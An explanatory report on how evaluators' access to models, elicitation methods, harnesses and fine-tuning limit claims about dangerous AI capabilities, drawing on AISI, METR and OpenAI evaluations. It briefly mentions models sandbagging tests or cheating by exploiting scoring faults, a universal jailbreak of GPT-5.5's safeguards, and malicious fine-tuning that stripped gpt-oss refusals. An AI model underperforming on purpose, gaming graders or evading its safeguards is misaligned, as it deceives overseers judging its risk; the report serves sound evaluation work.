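# How access to evaluation tools and model internals limits claims about dangerous AI capabilities

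## Capability claims and the access they need

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would cause serious harm if misused, such as breaking into a computer network, helping someone build a biological weapon, or carrying out research that leads to more powerful models. Developers, independent organisations and government institutes run these tests before a model is released. The results are used to judge whether the model has reached a capability threshold, a level of dangerous capability at which developers' policies and some laws call for further safeguards. That judgement depends on the tester's access, which can range from only typing in questions and reading the answers to retraining the model, examining its inner workings and reading the developer's own test reports.

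Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the American developer Anthropic announced in April 2026, illustrates the difficulty. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran it on two cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for rehearsing attacks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a person an estimated 20 hours, in 3 of 10 attempts. It failed to complete the other range, "Cooling Tower". According to The Decoder, Cooling Tower imitates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, and the model got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network.

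Three people might need to know what this failure proves. An employee of the developer has to judge whether the model stays below the company's threshold for attacks on infrastructure. An external evaluator, who tests models from outside the company, has to choose the wording of a report. A government official has to decide whether to warn the power stations. AISI cautioned that the result did not necessarily show that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems, because it had got stuck on the IT steps. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint (a later saved version of the same model) had solved Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. The model had changed in between, so this does not prove that the earlier version could have done it. But an official who had taken the failure to mean that the model could not carry out such an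 attack would have had reason to reconsider within a few weeks.

The three people are after different claims, and it helps to separate five:

1. The model can do X.
2. The model cannot do X (an inability claim).
3. The model does X at a given rate.
4. The model is better at X than some other model.
5. Releasing the model adds little risk.

### What a success proves and a failure does not

One verified success is enough to prove that a model can do X, so any one of the three complete runs of The Last Ones that AISI saw would have been sufficient. Someone has to read the record of the run to verify it, because a model can also reach the goal by finding an answer left accessible or by exploiting a fault in the scoring. The claim also has to be as narrow as the test. The ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI claimed only that Mythos Preview could attack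 small, weakly defended company systems once someone had given it access to the network.

A model that fails a task may lack the skill, but it may also have failed because the prompt was poor, the harness (the software that gives a model its tools and runs it through a task) lacked a tool it needed, or the run ended too soon. The model may also have refused, or held back on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Elicitation is the work of removing these obstacles so that the model performs as well as it can, through better prompts, better tools, repeated attempts or further training. Failures support a claim of inability only to the extent that the elicitation was adequate.

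A short formula makes this exact. Let S(e) be the score that a model would average on a task with elicitation method e, and let B be a budget of money, computing power and working time. The model's true capability under that budget is then

C(B) = max S(e), taken over all methods e that cost no more than B.

A tester tries one method or a few. For any method e₀ within budget B, S(e₀) cannot exceed C(B), because C(B) is the maximum over all such methods. The measured score is therefore a lower bound on capability, and the shortfall, C(B) − S(e₀), is the elicitation gap. The lower bound can fail in two ways. First, a score from a few runs is noisy and can land above the true average. For example, a tester who tries twenty prompts and reports only the highest score will tend to overshoot. Second, a model that cheats can score points for a skill it does not have.

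*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) recommends, for the same reason, that a provider publish its capability results as lower bounds, together with the conditions of elicitation, so that others know what it did and did not test. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that without those conditions, a claim about a model is only a claim about one testing configuration. *LLM Capability Limits* (2026) more formally describes an inner and an outer boundary around what a model can do. Better elicitation moves the inner boundary outwards, and the remaining gap measures how much the evaluation has left uncovered.

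The formula does not specify whose budget B should be. The natural choice for judging danger is the attacker's, and at least one developer's policy commits the company to matching its elicitation to the resources of the attackers it has in mind. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which quotes the policy, rated it at 75% on this point and found too little detail on what those resources are and how much computing power goes into further training. That criticism is fair, because a reader who does not know B learns little from the claim that a model failed under it.

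Statistics can make a run of failures look more conclusive than it is. Suppose a tester makes 30 independent attempts at a task and the model fails every time. If its true success rate were p, the chance of 30 straight failures would be (1 − p)³⁰. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095.

After 30 failed attempts and no successes, a tester can state with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 9.5%. At a rate of 9.5%, an attacker who can try ten times would succeed at least once about 63% of the time. Ten failures would give an upper bound of only 26%, and lowering the bound below 1% would require 299 failures without a success.

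All of this holds only for the method tried. The 9.5% is a bound on S(e₀), and repeating e₀ gives no information about a better prompt or harness. The attempts may also be less independent than they look. If a missing tool blocks the model at the third step every time, thirty failures give no more information than one. Cooling Tower has a similar weakness, because a model that cannot pass the IT steps will fail however good it is with industrial controls. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got stuck at the same steps.

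### Rates, comparisons and added risk

A claim about a success rate is sound when it states the conditions under which the rate was measured. AISI's estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is a good example. AISI estimates that in its own setup, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task (tokens are the word fragments a model reads and writes), the model would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take human experts 16 minutes, provided the tasks resemble those in its test suite. AISI adds that the token limit and the simple harness understate what models can do, but it keeps them because they make results comparable over time. The limit can determine whether a model solves a task. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks in the suite on every attempt under the limit, and it solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the limit.

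Small numbers of test runs make comparisons between models unreliable. On AISI's expert-level tasks, GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The order was reversed on The Last Ones, a cyber range. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 completed 2 of 10 runs and Mythos 3 of 10. With so few runs, the 95% intervals are about 3% to 56% for GPT-5.5 and about 7% to 65% for Mythos, so the range result cannot rank the two. AISI's May figures were 3 in 10 for GPT-5.5 and 6 in 10 for the newer Mythos checkpoint, but this wider gap could still be due to chance.

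More runs would reduce the noise, but both scores would still be lower bounds on capability, and the difference between two lower bounds does not bound the difference in capability. Suppose model P scores 60 and could reach 65 with better elicitation, while model Q scores 50 and could reach 80. The test ranks P above Q even though Q is more capable, and repeating the test will not correct this. Using the same harness for both models does not solve the problem either, because a harness may suit one model better than the other.

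The claim that a release adds little risk is the one most people care about and the hardest to support. It depends on what the model can do in an attacker's hands, whether its safeguards hold, and what attackers can already get elsewhere. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that some sceptics of Anthropic's warnings pointed to GPT-5.5, which matches Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. Equal scores would show that Mythos Preview adds little risk only if attackers could already use GPT-5.5 just as freely and the two models' elicitation gaps were similar.

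Safeguards add further uncertainty. According to The Decoder, AISI's testers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, which got past the safeguards on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* argues that the elicitation gap is the best argument for restricting a model, because a provider that cannot put a limit on what users will get the model to do has reason to limit who can use it. If the weights are open, anyone can download the model and the provider has no control over it after release, so elicitation has to happen before release.

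### Four kinds of access

In the formula, access determines which methods e a tester can try. An attacker's best method may be one that the tester had ample resources to try but no permission to use. In that case, the gap comes from the terms of access rather than a lack of effort.

Black-box access lets a tester send inputs to a model and see only its outputs. Grey-box access adds limited internals or controls, such as the probabilities the model assigned to each possible next token, or fine-tuning (further training on examples the tester chooses) through an interface. White-box access gives the tester full use of the model's weights, activations and gradients, and free choice of how to train the model further. Weights are the numbers set by training, activations are the values the model computes between input and output, and gradients measure how a small change to a weight or an input would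 change the result. Outside-the-box information is knowledge about how a model was built and how people use it, such as its training data, internal test results and incident records.

These terms come largely from *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024). The paper also describes a "de facto white-box" arrangement, in which the tester can run any procedure on the model's internals, but only on the developer's servers and without being able to copy the weights. Researchers disagree on whether grey-box access includes fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues exclude it. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) includes fine-tuning on custom data, but reserves for white-box access the freedom to choose the loss function, the quantity that training tries to reduce.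 The later division fits practice better, since developers have long offered fine-tuning through an interface without sharing the weights.

### The case against black-box audits

Casper and colleagues point out that black-box queries can show that a failure exists, by finding an input that produces it, but no finite number of queries can show that none exists unless the tester makes further assumptions. There are too many possible inputs to cover, so testers rely on their own ideas of what is worth trying and can miss failures they did not think to look for. If a filter stands between the user and the model, testers with only black-box access also cannot examine the two separately, and they can mistake a blocked answer for a lack of knowledge in the model.

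White-box access helps testers because it lets them direct their search instead of guessing. With gradients, a tester can calculate which change to an input brings the model closer to the forbidden behaviour. Many black-box attacks do this indirectly, and the best attacks on the leading closed models of 2023 were often developed on an open model and then transferred. A tester can also alter the activations directly, without looking for text that would produce them. A model that withstands this gives stronger assurance than any list of failed prompts. Testers can also use fine-tuning to find dormant abilities, because training on a small number of harmful examples can undo nearly all of a model's training to refuse and bring back skills that the refusals had hidden.

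Casper and colleagues' most ambitious argument is that access to internals could provide evidence that a model lacks a behavior or capability. Their example is a model that might flatter its users' political views. A black-box tester can only collect conversations and look for flattery. A white-box tester can also check whether the model's activations carry any trace of the user's politics, and if no classifier can find one, the model has nothing to base the flattery on. Casper and colleagues concede that such methods are imperfect and that thorough analysis of large models is an open problem. For dangerous capabilities, this approach is therefore more a hope than a working tool, and the case for white-box access is mainly that it allows a stronger search. In terms of the formula, the tester takes the maximum over a larger set of methods, which raises the result but still gives only a lower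 bound.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) reaches a different conclusion. It treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, but also credits it with exposing less of the developer's intellectual property, working for any kind of model, and showing how the system would behave in practice. The paper leaves open when an auditor needs more. Much of the disagreement disappears once the claim is specified. Black-box access is enough to show that a model can do X, and a success obtained that way is more informative than one that required modifying the weights, because an ordinary user could repeat it. The objections of Casper and colleagues still hold when the claim is that a model cannot do X. They apply even if the public will only have black-box access, because a few testers with a few weeks have to anticipate what many outsiders will find over months, and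 stronger tools are one way to make up the difference.

Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, reviewed published research and interviewed AI researchers. They sorted access into five categories: sampling outputs, fine-tuning, inspecting internals, modifying internals, and background information about the model. Sampling was enough for many evaluations that year, preferably after some fine-tuning for the purpose, though the researchers doubted that this would last. Missing background information was a bigger problem than one might expect. People could observe a capability but not explain it, because they did not know how the developer had trained the model. Bucknall and Trager recommended a special research interface with token probabilities, fine-tuning, stable versions of each model, and families of related models for comparison.

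External evaluators have gained somewhat more access since then. Charnock and colleagues reported in January 2026 that some had seen models' reasoning text, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had given British and American government testers several versions of their safety filters, with details of how they worked. But they found no external evaluator that had tried white-box access on a closed model. The evidence that white-box access uncovers hidden behaviour came from open models.

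### Model access, information and time

Charnock and colleagues distinguish three things a tester needs, which earlier discussions tended to conflate: access to the model, information about it, and time. They are mainly concerned with false negatives, where an evaluation misses a dangerous capability. But they point out that poor access also causes false positives, since a tester without time to repeat a test or context to interpret it may overstate the danger.

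Their version of black-box access includes more than a paying customer gets. It can include a helpful-only model, which lacks the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests; the raw chain of thought, which is the unedited reasoning text a model writes before it answers; and the ability to turn safety filters on or off. None of these gives access to the model's internals, but each removes a common explanation for a failure. With a helpful-only model, for instance, the tester no longer has to wonder whether a wrong answer was a disguised refusal.

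Access to information covers the training data, the deployed setup, and the developer's internal evaluations and safeguards. For each, the developer may provide anything from a bare assertion to full documents. Time is the most obvious constraint, since evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot design new tests, build a harness to suit the model or rerun tests that went wrong. They had about a week for Claude Sonnet 4.5. During a longer window, the developer may keep changing the model, so the version tested may not be the one released to the public.

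Charnock and colleagues combine the three into access levels, AL1 to AL3, and match them to three standards of "appropriate" access in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Each level includes everything in the level above it in the table.

| Level | Model access | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, with checkpoints, helpful-only versions, raw chain of thought and a switch for the safety filters | Topics included in and excluded from training, system prompt, assertions about internal tests, list of safeguards | At least 20 business days |
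| AL2 | Grey-box: fine-tuning on custom data, token probabilities, sampling settings, responses of the filters | Settings of the deployed system and its tools, detailed description of the developer's evaluation methods | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | White-box: activations, gradients, custom loss functions, direct access to the filters | Breakdown of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts, design of the developer's harness | More than 20 business days |

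Even AL1 requires much more time than the week evaluators had with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates or low-risk models, AL2 for significant jumps in capability, and AL3 when the release decision depends on the result. They think every leading developer could provide AL2 today.

The three ingredients can only partly substitute for one another. Token probabilities let a tester estimate a rate from fewer samples, which saves time. But full documentation will not reveal a backdoor that is detectable only in the activations, and a tester with four days can make little use of a large set of internal reports. The levels are also provisional. Charnock and colleagues based them on public accounts of access, which may not match what companies grant in private, and the European code can be interpreted in other ways.

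*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar-looking scale, AI Assurance Levels (AAL-1 to AAL-4), which instead rates how much confidence an audit of a whole company deserves. At the lower levels the auditor relies on what the company supplies, and at the top level the auditor can rule out serious deception by the company. The paper places the best current practice at AAL-1 and describes the upper two levels as not yet feasible. An evaluator with AL3 access to a single model could still be unable to vouch for the company behind it.

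The table below matches each of the five claims to the access it needs.

| Claim | Access it needs | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| The model can do X | Black-box access, one success, and a record of the run that excludes cheating | Whether it would also succeed outside the test conditions |
| The model cannot do X | A helpful-only version, fine-tuning, a budget to match the attacker's and weeks of time; white-box access and the developer's own test results make the claim stronger | Methods that nobody tried |
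| The model does X at a given rate | Black-box access to one fixed version, with many runs; token probabilities reduce the number of runs | The rate with another prompt, harness or budget |
| The model is better at X than another | The same access to both models, equal effort at eliciting each, and certainty about which versions are under test | Which of the two has the larger elicitation gap |
| Releasing the model adds little risk | Everything an inability claim needs, or else tests of the safeguards as deployed; in both cases outside-the-box information about users and incidents, and knowledge of what attackers already have | What attackers will learn to do with the model after release |

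## Elicitation: prompts, tools and further training

Elicitation can mean spending an afternoon rewriting a prompt, or doing a training run that uses millions of dollars' worth of computing. Anyone with an account can use the cheap methods, but usually only the company that owns a closed model can train it further at full scale.

### Six methods, from cheap to expensive

Prompting requires almost no resources. A tester can ask the model to reason step by step before it answers, or put a few solved examples before the question (few-shot prompting). Black-box access is enough for this, but an ordinary customer account is poorly suited to testing because the safeguards interfere and, as Charnock and colleagues point out, request limits can keep a tester from collecting enough runs.

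Tools such as a command line, a Python interpreter or a web browser let a model run the programs it writes, check its work and look up information it lacks. Testers still need only black-box access, provided the developer's interface lets the model call tools, but they have to supply the computers the tools run on and keep them secure.

The harness controls what input the model gets at each step, what information it carries over from earlier steps and when a run ends. Anyone with black-box access can write a harness, but a bad one can make the model perform worse. When METR (2024), a non-profit that measures what AI models can do on their own, ran GPT-4 in two well-known open-source harnesses, the model did noticeably worse in both than in METR's own very simple one. Developers have an advantage in writing harnesses because they know which message format and kind of memory they trained the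 model to work with.

A tester with more money can have the model produce many answers and select among them, by majority vote or by having a second model grade each one. The tester can also count a task as solved if any attempt succeeds, but this is fair only if an attacker could tell which attempt had worked. Someone running an exploit against a server finds out at once, while someone following a laboratory protocol might find out after weeks, or never. Selection requires black-box access and a large budget, and training a specialised grader also requires a model to train.

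In supervised fine-tuning, the tester collects examples of good answers, and further training on them adjusts the model's weights so that it produces similar ones. Fine-tuning a closed model requires grey-box access through an interface, and the developer decides which training methods that interface offers. Testers need only hardware and some skill to fine-tune an open-weight model.

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, an automatic grader scores the attempts, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. This does not require examples of good answers, so the model can get better at something that nobody on the testing team knows how to do. But the tester needs hundreds of tasks that a program can grade reliably, software for training at scale, a lot of computing power and control over how the weights change. Developers have all of this, but external evaluators,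 who often have only black-box access, do not have it for closed models. Anyone with enough money can attempt this kind of training on an open model.

### How much the methods gain

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, tried to put such improvements on a common scale. Five extra points on a mathematics test and five on a reading test are hard to compare, so they asked how much more training would have produced the same gain. Suppose a model trained with an amount of computing C scores p, and an enhancement raises its score to p\*. If an unenhanced model would need training compute C′ to reach p\*, then

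compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C.

Toolformer, a fairly small model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools, did better than GPT-3 on tests of facts, arithmetic and dates. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain on those tests was equivalent to more than a 20-fold increase in training compute. The table lists this estimate and some of the others.

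| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of each use, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on one set of language tests, lower on others | None | 5 to 50 times |
| Step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on many tests | None | About 10 times |
| Toolformer | Over 20 on facts, arithmetic and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
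| A harness that lets the model search and learn from its mistakes | Over 10 on a coding test | None | About 80 times |
| A trained grader that picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a mathematics test | About 0.05% | 200 times |
| Fine-tuning on instructions and human preferences | Over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many other tests | About 0.3% | Unchanged |

Fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the original training compute. Davidson and colleagues put the compute bill for training GPT-4 at about $50 million, so 1% would be $500,000, which many more groups can afford. For this reason, they suggested a safety buffer, in which a developer would introduce protective measures somewhat below the capability level it considers dangerous.

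Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and had little confidence in any single estimate of the gains. They also did not know how the gains would change as models grew, or how far the gains from several enhancements would add up. Most of the gains are narrow, so a model that does arithmetic as if it had 20 times the training has not improved as much at everything else.

METR tested GPT-4 on 195 tasks that included programming, repairing servers and answering research questions. With a simple harness, the raw version of the model succeeded 5% of the time. The June 2023 version, which OpenAI had trained further, reached 30% in the same harness. METR then added better tools and prompts, and had the model propose eight actions at every step, with a grader trained on 8,947 human ratings choosing one. These changes raised the score from 30% to 38%, but the increase was not statistically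 significant.

METR tentatively concluded that once a developer has competently trained a model to act on its own, outsiders will not easily make it dramatically better. But METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's interface, which was limited to supervised fine-tuning, and it acknowledged that full access to the weights might have produced much stronger results. Measurements from 2026 also cast doubt on the conclusion. The AISI has found that raising the cap on computing per task changes the capability it measures, and two changes to the harness tripled a model's score on one prominent benchmark.

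### One model, two harnesses

That benchmark is ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. Scores compare the number of actions a model takes with the number people need, so a score of 60% does not mean that the model won 60% of the games. The benchmark does not test a dangerous capability, but it provides an unusually clean example of elicitation because the organisation that runs it tested the same model in two harnesses and published both sets of results.

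GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, scored 7.8% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model had access only to its past moves and some brief notes, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. OpenAI then kept the reasoning and replaced deletion with compaction, which summarises a long history and continues from the summary. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it produced about a sixth as much output.

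On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize tested the successor, GPT-6 Astra, with both kinds of harness. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores between 17.5% and 62.7% with the Standard harness, depending on how much reasoning ARC Prize allowed. In that harness, the model has to choose what to write down and carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the reasoning and uses compaction, and with it Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9% across all six reasoning settings. The lowest of these scores came from a run with reasoning set to "none". The best adapter run cost about $19,000, compared with about $26,000 for the best Standard run.

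Astra's 62.7% can be compared directly with Sol's 7.8%, and the improvement is large. ARC Prize treats the comparison as like for like because every model gets the same minimal interface, which favours no provider and contains all the information needed to solve each game. The 99.9% shows that Astra can play these games about as efficiently as people do when it has the memory features its maker designed for it. That score is the highest of six results, and the run with the most reasoning scored 98.6%, so the last decimal means little.

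Mixing the two causes problems. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the comparison that spread after the launch, including in TNW's own coverage, set Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%. OpenAI's launch post quoted Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize as saying that Astra had beaten the human baseline for efficiency on 96% of levels. The quotation does not mention a harness, though ARC Prize's own account gives that figure for the adapter.

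OpenAI argues that anyone comparing models should use the settings that developers use in their products. This is a fair point, because the same interface can handicap one model more than another. A model that learned to rely on its earlier reasoning, for example, does much worse when the harness deletes it. ARC Prize replies that a truly general intelligence should manage with its own notes. That is reasonable to test, but it makes note-keeping part of the score. The Standard ranking is also a poor guide to each model's best performance. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%, less than half of Astra's result, yet TNW reports that it completed every level with a harness built by Nvidia.

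Suppose ARC-AGI-3 had tested attacks on computer networks, with a capability threshold at 90%. A tester who used only the Standard harness would have placed Astra 27 points below the threshold. The tester could have avoided this mistake without white-box access. The adapter uses documented features that any paying customer can switch on, and it keeps the model's reasoning available to the model without showing it to the tester. The tester needed to know how the developer runs the model in its own products and to investigate the strangely low score.

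### Fine-tuning a model for the worst case

Changing the prompts and tools used to test a model doesn't show what an attacker could do by retraining it. OpenAI had to consider this before it released the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. The released version refused dangerous requests, but anyone who downloaded it could train the refusals away, so testing only that version would not have shown what the model could do after retraining.

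Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, carried out the retraining inside OpenAI and called it malicious fine-tuning. They imagined an attacker who had good engineers, specialist data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They used the same reinforcement learning software that OpenAI uses for its reasoning models. In a first round, they rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero while largely preserving its general ability.

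For biology, they trained gpt-oss to use a web browser while answering expert questions. It had been furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so they had another OpenAI model, o3, plant errors in published protocols and trained gpt-oss to spot them. For cybersecurity, they used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which the solver breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text, and blocked the websites that contained solutions.

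The biology training partly worked. The released model had scored zero on one set of questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer, while the retrained model scored above the expert baseline. It still did worse than experts at debugging protocols. OpenAI had placed an earlier model, o3, below its "High" capability threshold. The retrained model beat o3 by one point on one internal biology test and scored lower on the others. In outside tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, the two scored about the same.

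The cyber training achieved very little. Scores on professional-level challenges rose by less than the margin of error, and every model scored zero on the simulated networks unless it received hints. Supervised fine-tuning and selection among several actions added at most four percentage points. Wallace and colleagues' plausible explanation is that the original model had never refused the cyber tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and that it failed mostly through general mistakes, such as misjudging time limits or giving up too early. OpenAI had already trained it extensively on those general skills.

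OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded the retrained model had not reached High capability in either field. This is far better evidence than a list of refused prompts, but it is still only a lower bound on the model's capability. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their harness was basic, that their data contained no real undiscovered software vulnerabilities, and that an attacker might gain more by restoring the hazardous documents OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. They also did not retrain the rival open models they used for comparison. That probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to its rivals than it was, but overestimating added risk is safer than underestimating it.

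Outsiders could not have repeated the experiment before the release, but METR (2025) reviewed the method under a nondisclosure agreement. It received an early draft, a detailed description of the training data and transcripts from a trial on a different model, o4-mini. OpenAI limited the review to suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days. METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent.

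Several of METR's urgent requests concerned ProtocolQA, the test of finding errors in protocols. It was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the experts, so its result was especially important. METR asked for further checks, and an earlier version of the test turned out to have overestimated performance. OpenAI corrected it and ran all the models again. METR also asked for training data that resembled the test more closely, and OpenAI added the protocols with planted errors. OpenAI also met urgent requests to state clearly what resources it assumed an attacker would have, and to provide results that separated refusals from lack of ability. It showed how scores changed with more computing, but only for one test.

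The remaining urgent request was for clear criteria for calling a model "High". OpenAI answered that it decides through a holistic process. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had registered thresholds for biology and chemistry internally in advance, but it did not share them. METR therefore counts five of the six urgent recommendations as implemented. OpenAI says it adopted nine of the 17 recommendations overall, while the figures in METR's table add up to eight. The missing thresholds matter more than this discrepancy because, although readers can see that OpenAI tried hard to raise the model's score, they cannot tell what score would have stopped the release.

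### Deciding when to stop

Testers cannot try everything, so they need rules about what to try and when to stop. METR (2024) drafted guidelines that sort failures by whether they would be easy to fix. A spurious failure has little to do with ability, as when the harness cuts off the instructions, or the model refuses or submits an answer without checking it despite having plenty of time. A real failure has no obvious fix, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical idea. METR also recognises that a fix for one task could cause trouble on another. For instance, a model that checks every step makes fewer mistakes but may run out of time.

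The tester works on a practice set of tasks and fixes the failures that can be fixed. This work can stop once the tester has dealt with all the major kinds of failure, or with the top five if new kinds keep appearing. The tester then moves to a separate test set, where real failures count as failures. If a failure is spurious, the tester fixes it and reruns the task, or counts the run as a success. At the end, the testers declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and ideally another team tries to prove them wrong. METR described this procedure as informed guesswork that it had not yet confirmed by experiment. Under METR's classification, failures caused by the discarded reasoning in ARC-AGI-3 look spurious, unless the tester has decided, as ARC Prize did, that coping without that reasoning is part of the skill being tested.

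Keeping the practice and test tasks apart guards against the opposite error, overfitting. A tester who adjusts a prompt fifty times on the same tasks may end up with one that suits their peculiarities and doesn't help on other tasks. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that elicitation can mislead either by leaving abilities hidden or by overfitting. The guide, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, asks evaluators to record every change, the reason for it and its effect on the score.

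*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, published by Britain's AISI in July 2025, describes a checklist that the institute's researchers use across their work on cyberattacks, autonomous systems and criminal misuse. An experiment starts with a baseline, a stated type of analysis and a small pilot study. Researchers then look for obvious failures, check that the model uses its tools properly and work through prompting techniques that might help. They also check that answers have not leaked into the material they use to improve the model. They report methods that did not work, so that colleagues don't repeat them and readers can see how wide the search was.

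AISI calls elicitation "part science, part craft", and its checklist leaves the more creative parts to evolving custom. The checklist can show that a tester was careful, but not that no better method exists. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) counts adequate elicitation among the core assumptions behind safety evaluations, and argues that many of these assumptions cannot currently be well justified. It proposes that regulation based on evaluations require developers to state and defend the assumptions, and to stop development if the defence is inadequate. Stating and defending them would add little to what a good protocol already produces. The requirement to stop would halt a great deal of work until there was agreement on what counts as adequate, which AISI's checklist does not settle.

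### Whose abilities the score describes

Hardly any user will write a special harness or make a model attempt a task hundreds of times, let alone spend a million dollars retraining it, so a sceptic might say that all this effort exaggerates the danger. Someone who wants to know how a model performs in a customer service application should test it with the prompts and settings that the application will use.

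Claims about danger depend on what attackers could do with a model. AISI's protocol treats elicitation as a way of modelling attackers, because they vary in technical skill, subject knowledge and computing power. A simple prompt with a browser might represent a novice, and a carefully built group of cooperating agents might represent a well-funded team. The same score can also mean different things for different attacks. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional cyber challenges. A group searching open-source code for weaknesses on its own machines could make that many attempts, but a group trying to stay unnoticed inside somebody else's network probably could not.

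If a company keeps a model's weights secure and offers no fine-tuning, a score obtained by reinforcement learning overstates what outsiders can get from the model. METR's guidelines still give reasons to measure what a model could do beyond its current performance: thieves might take the weights, employees might modify the model, and a very large number of users will together try far more prompts than any test team. Even a score obtained this way doesn't measure whether a novice would get further with the model than with an internet search. To find that out, researchers have to run an uplift study, which compares people who have the model with people who do not.

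The sceptic's argument is much weaker for open weights, because only one group has to do the expensive work. Wallace and colleagues note that assembling their biology data took more expertise than a novice would have, but a novice can download a model that experts have already retrained. METR pointed out a case that OpenAI's assumptions left out, in which a biology start-up with more money than the imagined attacker retrains the model heavily for legitimate research and publishes the result. Someone who intends harm could then download it.

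## The version of the model that is tested

Wallace and colleagues could retrain gpt-oss as they liked because they worked at the company that made it. Outside evaluators of a closed model test whichever version the developer gives them access to, and several different versions are called "the model".

Training produces a series of checkpoints, which can differ a good deal in ability. Developers often make a helpful-only version for testing, and they train the version meant for release to refuse harmful requests. The product that customers use usually also has classifiers, which are separate programs that screen requests and answers and block whatever looks dangerous.

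| Version | What sets it apart | The question a test of it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | A saved state from some point in training | What could the model do at that point? |
| Helpful-only version | No training to refuse harmful requests | What could someone get from the model after overcoming its refusals? |
| Released model with classifiers off | Trained refusals, no outer filter | What gets past the refusals alone? |
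| Product | Refusals, classifiers and rules for particular accounts | What does a customer get today? |

Suppose a model can complete 60% of a set of attacks, and its safeguards stop 95% of the attempts. Someone testing the model with its safeguards in place would measure a success rate of 3%. A far weaker model with no safeguards could also score 3%, so the tester could not distinguish the two from this result alone. A jailbreak that completely defeated the safeguards would raise the stronger model's rate to 60% but leave the weaker model's at 3%.

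### Refusals scored as failures

Most automatic graders mark a refusal as a wrong answer, so a model can score below a capability threshold even if it has the capability. One of the biology tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has 60 multiple-choice questions about the hands-on knowledge needed to create a biological threat. OpenAI uses the experts' consensus score of 80% as an indicative threshold. Astra scored 63.33%, below that threshold, but its score rose to 90% when OpenAI counted refusals and evasive partial answers as correct.

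Let n be the number of questions, c the number the model answers correctly and r the number it refuses. A tester can report any of three scores:

- c / n, which treats refusals as failures
- c / (n − r), which leaves the refused questions out
- (c + r) / n, which treats refusals as successes

If the model refused no questions, the share it could answer correctly would lie between c / n and (c + r) / n, where c is the number of correct answers, r the number of refusals and n the number of questions. Astra's two scores correspond to 38 correct answers, 16 refusals and 6 wrong answers, assuming it took the test once. It therefore got 38 of the 44 questions it didn't refuse right, or 86%. To reach the threshold, it would need to answer ten of the 16 refused questions correctly. It probably could, given its score on the others, although the refused questions may be harder.

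OpenAI treats the highest of these scores as a conservative upper bound. SecureBio, which tested Astra for OpenAI, instead left refused questions out of its accuracy scores. On OpenAI's other three tests for the same threshold, counting refusals as successes added 4 to 15 points but did not change any verdict.

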